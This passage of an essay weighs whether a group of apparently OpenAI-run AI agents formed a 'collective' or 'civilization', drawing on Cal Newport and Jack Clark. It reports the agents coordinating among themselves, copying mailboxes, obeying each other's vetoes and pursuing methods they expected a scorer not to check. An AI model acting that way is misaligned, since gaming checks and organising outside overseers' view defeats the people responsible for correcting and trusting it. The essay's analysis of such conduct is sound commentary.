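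The computer scientist Cal Newport, in *Are We at War with AI Agent “Civilizations”?*, prefers to describe agents as "prompt loops", in which a program repeatedly prompts a language model for the next step and then carries it out. Newport argues that a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer, and that models trained on science fiction tend to produce stories about rebellious machines. If he is right, dramatic excerpts from agents' output do not prove that the agents share a will.

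Newport also initially described a swarm as one loop dividing its work among smaller ones. Many coding agents work this way, but that is not what happened at OpenAI. In an update on 1 September, Newport acknowledged that hundreds of independent loops had been running, and added that communication between them was perhaps to be expected because OpenAI had reportedly tuned the model towards cooperation.

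Newport's warning about written reasoning is a good reason to doubt that the word "collective" reveals an identity. The warning applies less to the agents' actions, because they took assignments, copied mailboxes and obeyed vetoes whatever their reasoning meant. A reader's comment below the post adds that describing agents as having beliefs and goals can produce useful predictions. For example, agents that did not believe the scorer would check their methods would probably have stopped much sooner. That prediction does not require the agents to be conscious or to have formed a people.

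The group lasted days, formed around one test, and had almost no boundary, so "ad hoc collective", the phrase Clark (2026) uses in *Import AI 472*, seems to describe it better than "civilization". Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, worries that agents with their own means of communication could more easily develop misaligned goals. This could happen even in a group that does not resemble a civilization.

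The critics are right that OpenAI remains responsible, but its responsibility doesn't depend on which word people use. OpenAI trained the model to persist and to collaborate, and gave many of its agents impossible tasks. An operator can be responsible for the conditions in which a group forms even if it never intended a group to form.
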